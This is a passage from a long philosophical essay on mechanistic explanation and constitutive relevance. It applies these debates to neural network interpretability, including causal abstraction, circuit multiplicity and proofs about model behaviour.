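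The philosopher Bert Leuridan responded differently to the same difficulty, by giving up the fourth step. He argued that if Woodward's theory is right and an experimenter can manipulate the whole through the part and the part through the whole, then each causes the other, and constitutive relevance is a two-way form of causation. Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this would avoid the contradiction. But it would also mean that causes act instantly and in circles, between things that occupy the same place at the same time, which most philosophers who work on mechanisms don't accept. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, still rejects causation between levels and instead appeals to "fat-handed" interventions, which act along several routes at once.

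Harinen's suggestion was the most influential. It treats the behaviour of the whole as a relation between an input and an output, so the test involves three variables (the input, the part and the output) instead of two. For example, someone testing a brake doesn't intervene on "the braking" as a single thing, but squeezes the lever and watches the cable, or moves the cable and watches the pads.

### Matched interlevel experiments

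Building on this, Craver and colleagues reply that scientists never needed to intervene surgically on a whole with respect to its parts, though they accept that nobody can. They treat the phenomenon as a process that leads from an input (the touch on the worm's head) to an output (the worm's retreat). To find the components, an investigator looks for what lies on the way from one to the other.

Three experiments address this question, and they have rough counterparts in research on neural networks:

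- **Inhibit:** touch the worm's head while blocking the neuron, and see whether the retreat fails or changes.
- **Stimulate:** drive the neuron directly with an electric current, and see whether the worm retreats.
- **Detect:** touch the head, confirm that the worm retreats, and record whether the neuron becomes active.

Each experiment changes something at one stage of the process and measures something at a later stage. This is ordinary causation between separate events, so the argument about wholes and parts doesn't apply. Baumgartner and Casini accept that the new test avoids impossible interventions, so the reply succeeds on that point.

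Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the activity that the experimenter blocks or stimulates to be of the same kind as the activity that the detection experiment finds, and within an overlapping range. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and a steady train of 80 electrical pulses a second makes the worm turn. These experiments involve different activities, even if a report says that both "activated" the neuron. The mismatch can also be one of degree. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, but not at the extreme rates that can kill it. Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how much their ranges must overlap.

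If a part passes all these tests, the investigator has established that it is constitutively relevant. Craver and colleagues distinguish this evidence from what makes the claim true, which they call causal betweenness. A part is causally between the input and the output if the input helps to produce the part's activity and that activity helps to produce the output. The part need not make the output more likely. If a shot at goal goes in off the referee's head, the bounce is causally between the kick and the goal, even though a shot that hits the referee is unlikely to go in.

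### Two kidneys and a bottom bracket

Craver and colleagues present their test as sufficient for relevance but not necessary, and they give two examples of components that fail it.

Humans usually have two working kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the concentration stays normal, at least when the body is not under unusual strain. As with an OR gate, the inhibition experiment therefore shows no effect, even though the removed kidney had been helping to regulate the concentration.

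The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, so the bracket passes the inhibition experiment. But adjusting the bracket can't drive a bicycle along a flat road, as turning the spindle can, so there is no stimulation experiment for it to pass. Detection fails too, because the bracket does its job by staying the same while the rider pedals. Craver and colleagues think every mechanism depends on stable structures like this. In the worm, for instance, a touch doesn't change the structure of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

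Investigators can also establish the relevance of such parts by looking at the order of events, or at anatomy, which might show that two neurons have no connection through which one could affect the other. Craver and colleagues also think betweenness explains why the experiments miss these parts. A redundant part is on the way from input to output, but removing it makes no difference. They say the bracket is between pedalling and moving because it is part of an event that happens between them.

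That standard is less strict than Craver's in 2007, which excluded background conditions. For example, a person needs a beating heart to complete words from their first letters, but Craver did not count the heartbeat as part of the mechanism for that task.

### A part that passes every experiment and transmits nothing

In their 2025 paper, Baumgartner and Casini object that betweenness has no clear meaning. If it only means lying on a causal path from input to output, the test requires more than is needed. Detection shows that the input affects the part, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that the part affects the output, so the third experiment and the matching condition are unnecessary.

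However, influence doesn't always travel the whole length of a path. Suppose a drug lowers testosterone, and testosterone affects hair growth only when it falls below a certain level. There is a path from the drug to testosterone and another from testosterone to hair, but if the drug never brings testosterone below that level, it never makes hair grow. The matching condition seems designed to exclude such cases, because the levels the drug produces don't overlap with the levels that matter for hair. So perhaps a part is between the input and the output only if influence can pass through it.

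Baumgartner and Casini then describe a system that passes the whole test, including matching, even though the input never influences the output through the part. The system has two routes from input to output, one through the part under test and one through a bypass that is on exactly when the input is on. Everything is either on or off, except for a background context with three possible states.

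| Context | When the part is on | When the output is on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | When the part and the bypass are both on |
| 2 | Only if an experimenter switches it on | When the part is on |
| 3 | When the input is on | When the bypass is on |

The experimenters don't control the context, and they happen to run each experiment in a different one:

- **Inhibit, in context 1.** They turn on the input, which turns on the bypass. The part is on anyway, so the output comes on. When they switch off the part, the output goes off.
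- **Stimulate, in context 2.** They switch on the part, and the output comes on.
- **Detect, in context 3.** They turn on the input. The part comes on, and so does the output.

The part takes the same values, on and off, in all the experiments, so the experiments match. The part therefore counts as a component under Craver and colleagues' test. But the input affects the part only in context 3, and the part affects the output only in contexts 1 and 2, so the input does not affect the output through the part in any context.

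Baumgartner and Casini instead recommend an established test, in which the experimenter keeps the context stable, holds the bypass at the value it would have had anyway, and changes the input. If the output changes, the influence must have gone through the part. In this system, the output never changes in this test. When the experimenter holds the part fixed rather than the bypass, changing the input still changes the output in context 3, so the bypass does carry influence.

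The counterexample succeeds against the test as Craver and colleagues state it, but it depends on changing the context between experiments. In any one of the three contexts, at least one experiment fails. The 2007 version required both of its changes to be possible in the conditions relevant to the explanation, and a similar clause in the new test would deal with this case. Such a clause may be hard to follow in practice. One laboratory might inhibit a neuron in anaesthetized animals while another records from it in awake animals, and neither may know that the difference matters.

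Craver and colleagues could also defend their view by saying that the part belongs to the mechanism in context 1 even though it transmits nothing. In that context the part is on whatever the input is, and the output depends on its being on. The bottom bracket has the same role, and they count it as a component.

Baumgartner and Casini reply that pedalling doesn't affect the bracket, so the bracket can't be *causally* between pedalling and moving. If the bracket still counts as a component because the bicycle wouldn't move without it, then so do gravity, moderate temperatures and the friction of the road. Craver and colleagues could exclude these by requiring components to be parts of the bicycle. But they dropped that requirement in 2021, and Baumgartner and Casini argue that restoring it would bring back the original problem.

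This last step seems too quick. The original problem came from intervening on the whole, but we can require a component to be part of the bicycle without intervening on the bicycle as a whole. The real problem with restoring the parthood requirement is that some phenomena have no obvious whole. Craver and colleagues mention the erosion of a riverbank and the scattering of light that makes the sky blue. They would need another way to tell components from surroundings in these cases, and they haven't offered one.

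### What a failed experiment proves

The more damaging objection is that the new test can never show that a part is irrelevant. A part that fails one of the experiments might still be relevant, like a kidney or a bracket. Blood flow fails the inhibition experiment, and Craver excluded it for that reason in 2007. The 2021 test gives no grounds for excluding blood flow, or the ashtray, from an explanation. Craver's original standard was that a good explanation cites all and only the relevant components, but the new test can't show that an explanation includes irrelevant ones.

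Baumgartner and Casini note that several philosophers have adopted the new test to settle whether a device outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. But the test is bound to favour those who want to include the device, because it can show that a device is part of the person's thinking but can never show that it isn't.

Craver and colleagues can't simply go back to treating an intervention's lack of effect as proof that the part is irrelevant. Blood flow changes when someone performs a task, but preventing the change doesn't affect performance. A kidney changes its activity when the blood plasma becomes too concentrated, but removing one kidney doesn't affect regulation of the concentration. The detection and inhibition experiments give the same pattern of results in both cases, yet only the kidney is a component. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs other experiments,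 such as removing both kidneys. Failing to detect an effect is good evidence that a part is irrelevant only if nothing else could have taken over the part's role.

Baumgartner and Casini also object that constitutive relevance has turned into ordinary causation. A touch on the head changes the input but not the phenomenon, which is now the relation between input and output. Changing that relation would require something like rewiring the worm. The new account doesn't identify a special, non-causal kind of explanation, which was the aim in 2007. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which parts contribute to the phenomenon. Statisticians already have methods for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and Craver and colleagues welcome the connection.

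### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, No De-Coupling, makes the original objection into a definition. If nothing can change the mimosa's leaf movement without also changing its cells, then perhaps that inseparability is what constitutive relevance consists in. According to their theory, a part is relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to some set of parts that meets four conditions:

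1. **Parthood:** what the parts do takes place within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies.
2. **Coupling:** every cause of the phenomenon that the investigators are considering also causes a change in at least one part in the set.
3. **Minimality:** removing any part from the set would break the coupling.
4. **No De-Coupling:** the coupling survives however many further causes of the phenomenon the investigators take into account.

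Minimality excludes the car's air conditioning and its ashtray. Starting the engine starts both the air conditioning and the journey, and a crash can dent the ashtray and stop the car. But these events also affect the engine, so a set that contains the engine stays coupled to the journey without the air conditioning or the ashtray. The last condition excludes coincidences. If investigators consider only power cuts, the lift and the light inside it always stop together. The emergency stop button halts the lift but leaves the light on, so the two are no longer coupled once investigators consider the button as well.

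On this theory, no single experiment can establish relevance, even under ideal conditions. Investigators must keep looking for a way to change the phenomenon without changing any part in the set. If they find one, they must reject the set, though any particular part might still belong to another set. If they search widely and find none, they infer that the parts constitute the phenomenon, because that would explain why nobody can change the phenomenon without changing the parts. A model with only common causes would fit the same data but would not explain why the search failed.

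Because the definition uses "if and only if", it covers irrelevance as well as relevance. It also distinguishes constitutive relevance from causation. These were two of Craver's aims in 2007, and matched experiments achieve neither. The theory also counts both kidneys as relevant, since each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not the same one.

Its treatment of the bracket is less convincing. Baumgartner and Casini exclude the bracket because, they say, it shares no causes with the bicycle's movement. But a blow that bends the bracket can also stop the bicycle. That blow would also stop the spindle, so Minimality might exclude the bracket anyway, much as it excludes the ashtray.

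But Minimality may then exclude too much. Suppose everything that alters the car's movement also alters the turning of its wheels. Then the wheels by themselves are coupled to the movement, so no set that contains both the wheels and the engine is minimal. The engine is relevant only if it belongs to a minimal set without the wheels. It might form such a set by itself if every change in the car's movement also affected the engine, but a driver who presses the clutch and brakes can slow the car without slowing the engine. Whether the engine belongs to some other minimal set depends on which parts and causes the investigators distinguish, and it is odd for the engine's relevance to depend on that.

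No De-Coupling is also harder to apply in practice. Craver's test requires a few experiments of a kind that neuroscientists already do, while No De-Coupling requires an open-ended search with no general rule for when to stop. In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini left open how well their theory fits the way scientists reason about mechanisms. By 2025 they could cite other philosophers who think their theory fits it better than mutual manipulability does.

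Both sides in this dispute assume that someone has already divided the system into candidate parts, an assumption the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall has challenged. They agree about what would happen if someone removed the bracket and disagree only about whether it belongs to the mechanism, which further experiments on the bicycle are unlikely to settle.

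## The view that the purpose of the explanation decides

Pluralists think the right way to divide a system into candidate parts depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous advice may need to divide it differently from someone who wants to know why it makes arithmetic mistakes, and neither division has to be the true one.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this view to neural networks. They reject the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", which they find in the field's talk of "ground truth" features and of carving networks at their joints. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can get a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on how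 they set it up. Williams and colleagues suspect that there may be no unique set of features to find, though researchers often take this variation as a sign that they haven't yet found the real ones. Similarly, biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one of these levels is correct.

On this view, called explanatory pluralism, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene. Evidence still constrains the choice of decomposition, because once researchers have fixed a purpose, experiments can show whether a given set of attention heads serves it.

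### Quarter-neurons

When neurotransmitters reach one end of a brain cell, the cell releases neurotransmitters at the other end. The textbook explanation is that channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in, which causes more channels to open along the cell. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, compares this with a model that divides the cell into four large chunks. The neurotransmitters change the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitters. Everything in this model is true, and the causes are in the right order, but it is plainly a bad explanation.

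Franklin-Hall argues that accounts of mechanism can't explain why a quarter of a neuron isn't a proper part. Craver requires parts to have stable properties, but a quarter-neuron's relevant property, its ability to pass on the signal, lasts as long as the whole cell works. A quarter-neuron also passes the test of mutual manipulability, since stimulating the cell changes each quarter and interfering with a quarter changes what the cell does. Franklin-Hall compares accepting only the parts that scientists accept to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

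The same trick works on GPT-2 small. Cut its 12 layers into four blocks of three, and each block passes all these tests.

A pluralist can answer that the quarters are bad parts because they are nearly useless. Unlike the quarter-neuron model, the textbook model helps a biologist predict what happens when a toxin blocks the sodium channels. Nobody could use the four blocks of GPT-2 to work out which prompts will cause it to make errors. But an engineer who has to spread the model over four chips might find those blocks ideal, and a pluralist can accept that.

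This answer doesn't address the opposite mistake of including too much detail. Franklin-Hall also describes an atom-by-atom model of the cell, which would in principle predict everything the textbook model does and more. If prediction and control were all that mattered, the best explanation of a network would be the full list of its weights. Pluralists therefore have to weigh an explanation's benefits against the difficulty of using it, which requires some measure of simplicity.

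### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the formal version of this view. It maps the variables of a simple high-level model to parts of a network. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Several high-level models can be abstractions of the same network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes a good example. A network receives four objects and has to answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. An obvious high-level model has three variables:

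- L is 1 if the first two objects match, and 0 otherwise.
- R is 1 if the last two objects match, and 0 otherwise.
- O, the answer, is 1 if L = R, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a researcher thinks that one group of neurons carries L and another carries R. They can test this by running the network on a base input while replacing the activity of the L neurons with their activity on a second input, the source. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with a prediction of the result.

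| Run | Objects | L | R | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | D E F F | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with L from the source | A A B C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct answer is "no" for both inputs, but the high-level model predicts "yes" for the patched run. If the neurons were irrelevant, the network would still output "no". It would also output "no" if they carried all of the network's information about the input, because the patched run would then be the same as the source run. A "yes" is therefore evidence for the map. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network gives the predicted answer.

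A simpler model might have L as its only intermediate step and compute the answer from L and the last two objects. Any map that works for the three-variable model also works for this one. The two models are compatible and differ only in how much detail they include, which is the kind of variety pluralists expect.

The variables needn't correspond to separate neurons. A researcher can transform the activations with a reversible function φ, such as a rotation, swap some of the transformed coordinates, then apply φ⁻¹ and let the network continue. In practice, a training procedure searches for the φ that makes the swaps succeed most often.

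Coordinates that aren't part of any variable keep their values from the base run. The experiment therefore shows that L can have its effect without these coordinates changing, but it doesn't show what would happen if they changed.

### From explained components to an explained whole

Explanations of a network's components may fail when put together, even if each is correct in nearly all cases. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms to guard against this. It treats the network and its explanation as two programs with the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom requires agreement on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

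| | Check one step by itself | Check all steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare internal states** | *Component equivalence:* starting from the network's own state, the explanation's step gives the network's next state. | *Prefix equivalence:* starting from the input, the explanation's steps give the network's state at that point. |
| **Compare final outputs** | *Component replaceability:* replacing one step of the network with the explanation's step leaves the output the same. | *Prefix replaceability:* replacing all the steps so far leaves the output the same. |

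An explanation can pass the checks on single steps and still fail the others. If each step disagrees with the network on at most 1% of inputs, the first *k* steps together may disagree on up to *k*%, so with 100 steps there is no guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues can derive a similar bound for replaceability only under strong assumptions, such as that every step of the network is reversible.

They demonstrated the problem on a small transformer that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula with ten clauses. In their explanation, the first step reads the clauses, the second step's neurons check particular assignments, and the third answers "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active. They then damaged the explanation by replacing 1% of the clauses with random ones. The results of the single-step checks on the second and third steps didn't change, because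 each check starts from the network's own undamaged state. But the error rate on the prefix check of the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

Errors can also shrink from one step to the next. Even the undamaged explanation got the state of the neurons wrong on 18% of formulas, but most of these errors disappeared in the third step, which combines many neurons.

A researcher who applies the axioms to a circuit also has to represent the rest of the model. Palumbo and colleagues suggest representing it as a dummy component that does nothing relevant to the task, which makes it possible to test whether the other components can be ignored. They sketch this for the circuit that completes sentences with the right name in GPT-2 small, but they couldn't fully evaluate it because the published account doesn't specify how heads with the same job combine their outputs. Replacing one component at a time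 can also miss mistakes about redundant components. They propose replacing components in every combination, but have no efficient way to do this.

### How many explanations fit one network

If several explanations pass the same tests, it matters whether they are compatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for incompatible explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

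They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 subnetworks, each of which gave every answer correctly on its own. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. They then started with two algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. One algorithm computes "A or B, but not both", and the other computes "A without B, or B without A". Both fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

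As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These counts probably overstate the problem, because two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, and XOR has only four cases to get right, apart from noise in the inputs. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also found signs of the problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was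 high.

Sutter and colleagues have a more extreme result. They prove that, if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Every output can be reached from some state of each layer.
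4. The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains why this is possible. If a hidden state still identifies the input, a sufficiently flexible φ can compute L from it, even if the network never does. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return whichever hidden state leads to the required answer, so the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

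Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, and found that they can succeed even when the network can't solve the task. With a flexible φ, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on completing a sentence with the right name.

### What pluralism can and cannot absorb

Pluralists can easily accept two explanations that differ in detail or serve different purposes. But that doesn't account for the results of Méloux and colleagues, who held the purpose fixed. They mention the pragmatic reply that if several explanations are equally good for prediction and control, it doesn't matter which one we use.

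But explanations that are equally good for one purpose may not be equally good for another. If two subnetworks can each compute XOR alone, either is enough for predicting the network's answers, but removing only one won't stop the network from computing XOR. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices an analyst could reasonably make in finding a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. So pluralists need to state a purpose precisely enough to settle which interventions' effects an explanation has to predict correctly.

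The best choice of parts seems to depend on the purpose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task, but that different tasks use largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. Whole components might therefore be better for describing how a model usually performs a task, and neurons for changing one ability without damaging others.

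An explanation needs more than high interchange accuracy to be useful, so the theorem about unrestricted maps does not trivialize pluralism. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. A pluralist who wants predictions about new cases can reject that map without appealing to the network's true structure.

Another response is to restrict φ to linear functions, such as rotations. Palumbo and colleagues give an example in which this helps. Suppose a component computes 1/*x*, and a rival explanation is that it stores *x* and a later component takes the reciprocal. Interchange interventions can't distinguish these explanations, because swapping *x* and swapping 1/*x* have the same effect. But a straight line meets the curve of 1/*x* at no more than two points, so a linear map can't turn *x* into 1/*x* for more than two values of *x*.

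Sutter and colleagues also found that, during training, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely than the accuracy of flexible maps did. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that some features aren't stored that way. The choice of map needs a justification that causal abstraction doesn't provide.

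### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) suggests more general grounds for choosing between explanations, partly in response to a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Its list of explanatory virtues includes accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the data it was built on), fruitfulness (how probable it makes new data), simplicity, and unification (how well it connects separate observations).

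They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They define this using

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the accuracy of explanation E and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this quantity. Adding an exception to cover one awkward case improves the accuracy, but it should cost more in complexity than it gains.

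Unrestricted maps do badly by these standards if we count the map as part of the explanation. They are very complex, they can fail on new names, and an equally good map exists for a rival algorithm. The virtues help less with XOR, where Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently.

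Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework isn't purely pragmatic either. They count something as a virtue only if it reliably indicates truth, whereas a pluralist could value simplicity just because simple explanations are easier to use. If a crude explanation works well for monitoring a model but misdescribes its mechanism, a pluralist can call it a good explanation for that purpose, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would want a more accurate one.

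### Four purposes

People who study part of a network for safety reasons usually want to predict what the model will do, steer it, detect a behaviour when it occurs, or rule the behaviour out. What must be true of the unstudied parts differs greatly among these purposes.

A partial explanation has to meet the fewest requirements when its purpose is prediction. The rest of the network can work in any way, as long as it keeps behaving as it did in the tests. A circuit that reproduces the model's answers on a sample of prompts is good evidence about similar prompts, but much weaker evidence about others. The choice of sample also matters, since *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

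For steering, the rest of the network has to pass the change on without compensating for it or causing harmful side effects. If the aim is to encourage a behaviour, one effective intervention is enough, even if other parts could also produce the behaviour. Suppressing a behaviour is harder, since any remaining pathway may be enough to produce it.

A detector can work by monitoring something that doesn't cause the behaviour, just as a smoke alarm detects fires by monitoring smoke. If little else in the network sets the detector off, then its going off is good evidence of the behaviour. When it doesn't go off, that is good evidence of absence only if the behaviour rarely happens without triggering it, which depends on parts of the network that the detector doesn't monitor.

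Ruling out a behaviour demands the most. One clear example shows that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, we have to cover every relevant input and every route through the network. Suppose the behaviour occurs whenever some score s(x) exceeds a threshold θ. Write the score as

s(x) = p(x) + r(x)

where p(x) is what the explanation predicts from the part and r(x) is whatever is left over, including any interactions. If p(x) is never more than *a*, the behaviour is impossible as long as r(x) is always less than θ − *a*. Knowing that r(x) is zero on average doesn't help, because it could still be very large on a few inputs. We need an upper bound on everything the explanation leaves out.

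*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard this is, even for a tiny model. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They set everything unexplained to the values that would do the most damage, rather than to its average, as mean ablation would. If the model still gives the right answer with those values, it will be right whatever the unexplained part does.

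| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the division into three paths and the unimportance of word order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Proofs that rely more on the explanation need much less computation, but they also guarantee less. They guarantee less because of how they bound the errors, not because the explanation is poor. The pattern it describes in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next largest one. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the underlying matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so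 the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

Even the second proof wouldn't rule out a rare failure. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a guarantee of 95.3% leaves room for nearly 800,000 mistakes. Such a guarantee might be fine for estimating performance, but a dangerous behaviour could occur on far fewer inputs.

For future work, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a reasoned estimate of the typical case. That would give tighter results, but it would show only that the behaviour is unlikely, and only if the unexplained parts have no unexpected structure. They also speculate that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, a researcher could understand a part very well and still have to compute with most of the network to rule out any behaviour.

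## The view that some systems cannot be explained part by part

Pluralists accept many ways of dividing up a system, but they still expect one of them to suit the purpose at hand. Some philosophers and scientists think no division will work for certain systems, including brains and perhaps large neural networks. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) define mechanistic explanation as explanation that uses both decomposition and localization. They argue that systems neuroscience, which studies how large networks of brain regions work together, already contains good explanations that use neither.

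### Explanations that cite the shape of a network

Silberstein and Chemero's examples include explanations of disorders such as schizophrenia and autism in terms of how the brain is connected overall. Researchers who explain the disorders this way treat the brain as a graph, with regions as nodes, and measure its shape using properties such as the clustering coefficient and the characteristic path length. The clustering coefficient is the tendency of two nodes that share a neighbour to be linked to each other, and the characteristic path length is the average number of steps between two nodes.

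Suppose 1,000 nodes form a ring, each linked to the five nearest on either side. Two-thirds of the pairs of nodes that share a given neighbour are also linked to each other, and getting from one node to another takes about 50 steps on average. Redirecting one link in a hundred to a random node hardly changes that fraction, but it cuts the average number of steps by more than half. The result is a small-world network, in which groups of neighbours can specialize and still reach the rest quickly.

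It makes little difference which links someone redirects. By the same reasoning, two patients could lack different long-range connections and still have the same increase in path length. If the path length explains their symptoms, one explanation covers both patients, even though they share no damaged part. This seems to be the best case for explaining a system without localizing anything, because path length is a real property of the brain that no single region has.

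Mechanists reply that the shape of a network is just the organization of its parts. *Network Organization in Health and Disease* (2013) presents graph theory as a tool for studying how a mechanism's many parts work together. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, gives the example of a memory study in which people drove a passenger between shops in a virtual town, then answered questions about which shops were close together or which they had visited first. The same broad brain areas synchronized their activity for both kinds of question, but at 1–4 cycles per second for distance and 7–10 for order. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, was the most central node in both cases. The researchers concluded that it coordinates a slow rhythm across the brain while areas of the cortex reactivate particular memories.

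Measuring the network's shape helped researchers assign functions to its parts in that study, but this doesn't show that they can always do so. A mechanist could list each patient's missing connections, but the lists would leave out what the two patients have in common.

### A network in which no connection has its own job

Bechtel and Richardson did much to make decomposition and localization central to the philosophy of biology, but in *Discovering Complexity* (1993) they accepted that these strategies might not work for connectionist networks, as people then called neural networks. They allowed that such a network may perform a task even though none of its units performs a recognizable sub-task.

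A small network shows how this can happen. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs their sum weighted by ½, ½, ½ and −½. Its task is to output +1 for patterns A, B and C, and −1 for pattern D.

| Pattern | Inputs | What each connection contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +½, +½, +½, −½ | +1 |
| B | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +½, +½, −½, +½ | +1 |
| C | +1, −1, +1, −1 | +½, −½, +½, +½ | +1 |
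| D | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +½, −½, −½, −½ | −1 |

For each pattern, three connections push the output the right way and one, a different one for each pattern, pushes it the wrong way. If someone removes any one connection, all four answers still have the right sign. No single connection is the one that recognizes D, even though the connections' contributions just add, which makes the interaction I(A, B) between any two of them zero. Weak coupling therefore doesn't guarantee that each part has its own function.

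But the example also supports the mechanists. Adding ½, −½, −½ and ½ to the four weights changes the answer to D from −1 to +1 and leaves the other three answers the same. Those four numbers are pattern D at half its size. So the network's answer to D does have a location, and it still counts as a part even though it is a direction across all four connections. However, finding this part requires already knowing pattern D, and the other answers stay the same only because the four patterns are uncorrelated. If D resembled A, the same adjustment would also change the answer to A.

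Bechtel and Richardson discuss interconnected networks under the heading "Emergent Mechanism", so they evidently thought a system could still be explained as a mechanism when localization fails. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the opening chapter of the same book, they describe decomposition and localization as a heuristic that doesn't suit every problem. They think researchers can learn as much from a failed localization as from a successful one.

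### The assumption behind reverse engineering

A harsher criticism is that researchers rely on decomposability without ever having shown it. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, writes the assumption as

P(S) = P₁(S₁) ∧ P₂(S₂) ∧ … ∧ Pₘ(Sₘ)

Here P(S) is the claim that system S has some capacity, such as memory, and ∧ means "and". Each term on the right is the claim that one component has one sub-capacity. The equation holds only if the capacity breaks down into sub-capacities, each sub-capacity belongs to a particular component, and the components keep their properties when someone takes the system apart.

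Schierwagen's main example is the cortical column. Two large projects to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and SyNAPSE, relied on the idea that the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, all doing much the same computation. Later work found that the density and types of neurons vary, and that some species lack columns. Nobody has found the circuit that was supposed to do this computation.

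That is a good reason to distrust one decomposition, but a different one might work. Schierwagen gives two arguments that no decomposition will work. One is that many different internal organizations can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the organization from the behaviour. This matters less for an artificial network, because researchers can read and change its weights, but Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations even with that access.

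Schierwagen takes the other argument from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system complex if some models of it can't be computed. Such a system contains loops in which the parts depend on the whole, and dividing it up breaks the loops that make it complex. Whatever this implies about brains, a neural network is a program that runs on an ordinary computer, so it seems to be simple by Rosen's definition. Schierwagen equates Rosen's complex systems with those that can't be decomposed, but then every computer program would be decomposable, which is hard to believe.

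In *Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel treats loops as a reason to study organization more closely, and doesn't think they require a new kind of science. His example is the governor on James Watt's steam engine. When the flywheel turns too fast, two weighted arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the flywheel. No single part keeps the speed steady, but anyone who knows what each part does and how the parts are connected can see why it stays steady.

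Yeast is a less tidy case. A yeast cell spends some ATP, the molecule that carries its energy, to start breaking down sugar, and gets more back. Normally, one of the early products indirectly slows the first step. A mutant without this feedback keeps spending ATP on the first step and fails to grow, even with plenty of glucose. Biologists explained this failure by identifying a loop and the parts in it. Bechtel accepts that a part may operate differently inside the system than outside it, as an enzyme does when the concentrations around it change. The governor and the yeast show that a system with feedback can still be explained by its parts, though in other such systems the parts may be harder to pick out.

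### Functional localization fallacies

Many claims that a particular part performs a particular function are wrong, even in systems whose parts do have functions. Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, lists five common mistakes, which he calls functional localization fallacies. He supports mechanistic explanation and wants researchers to understand and correct for the biases of their methods.

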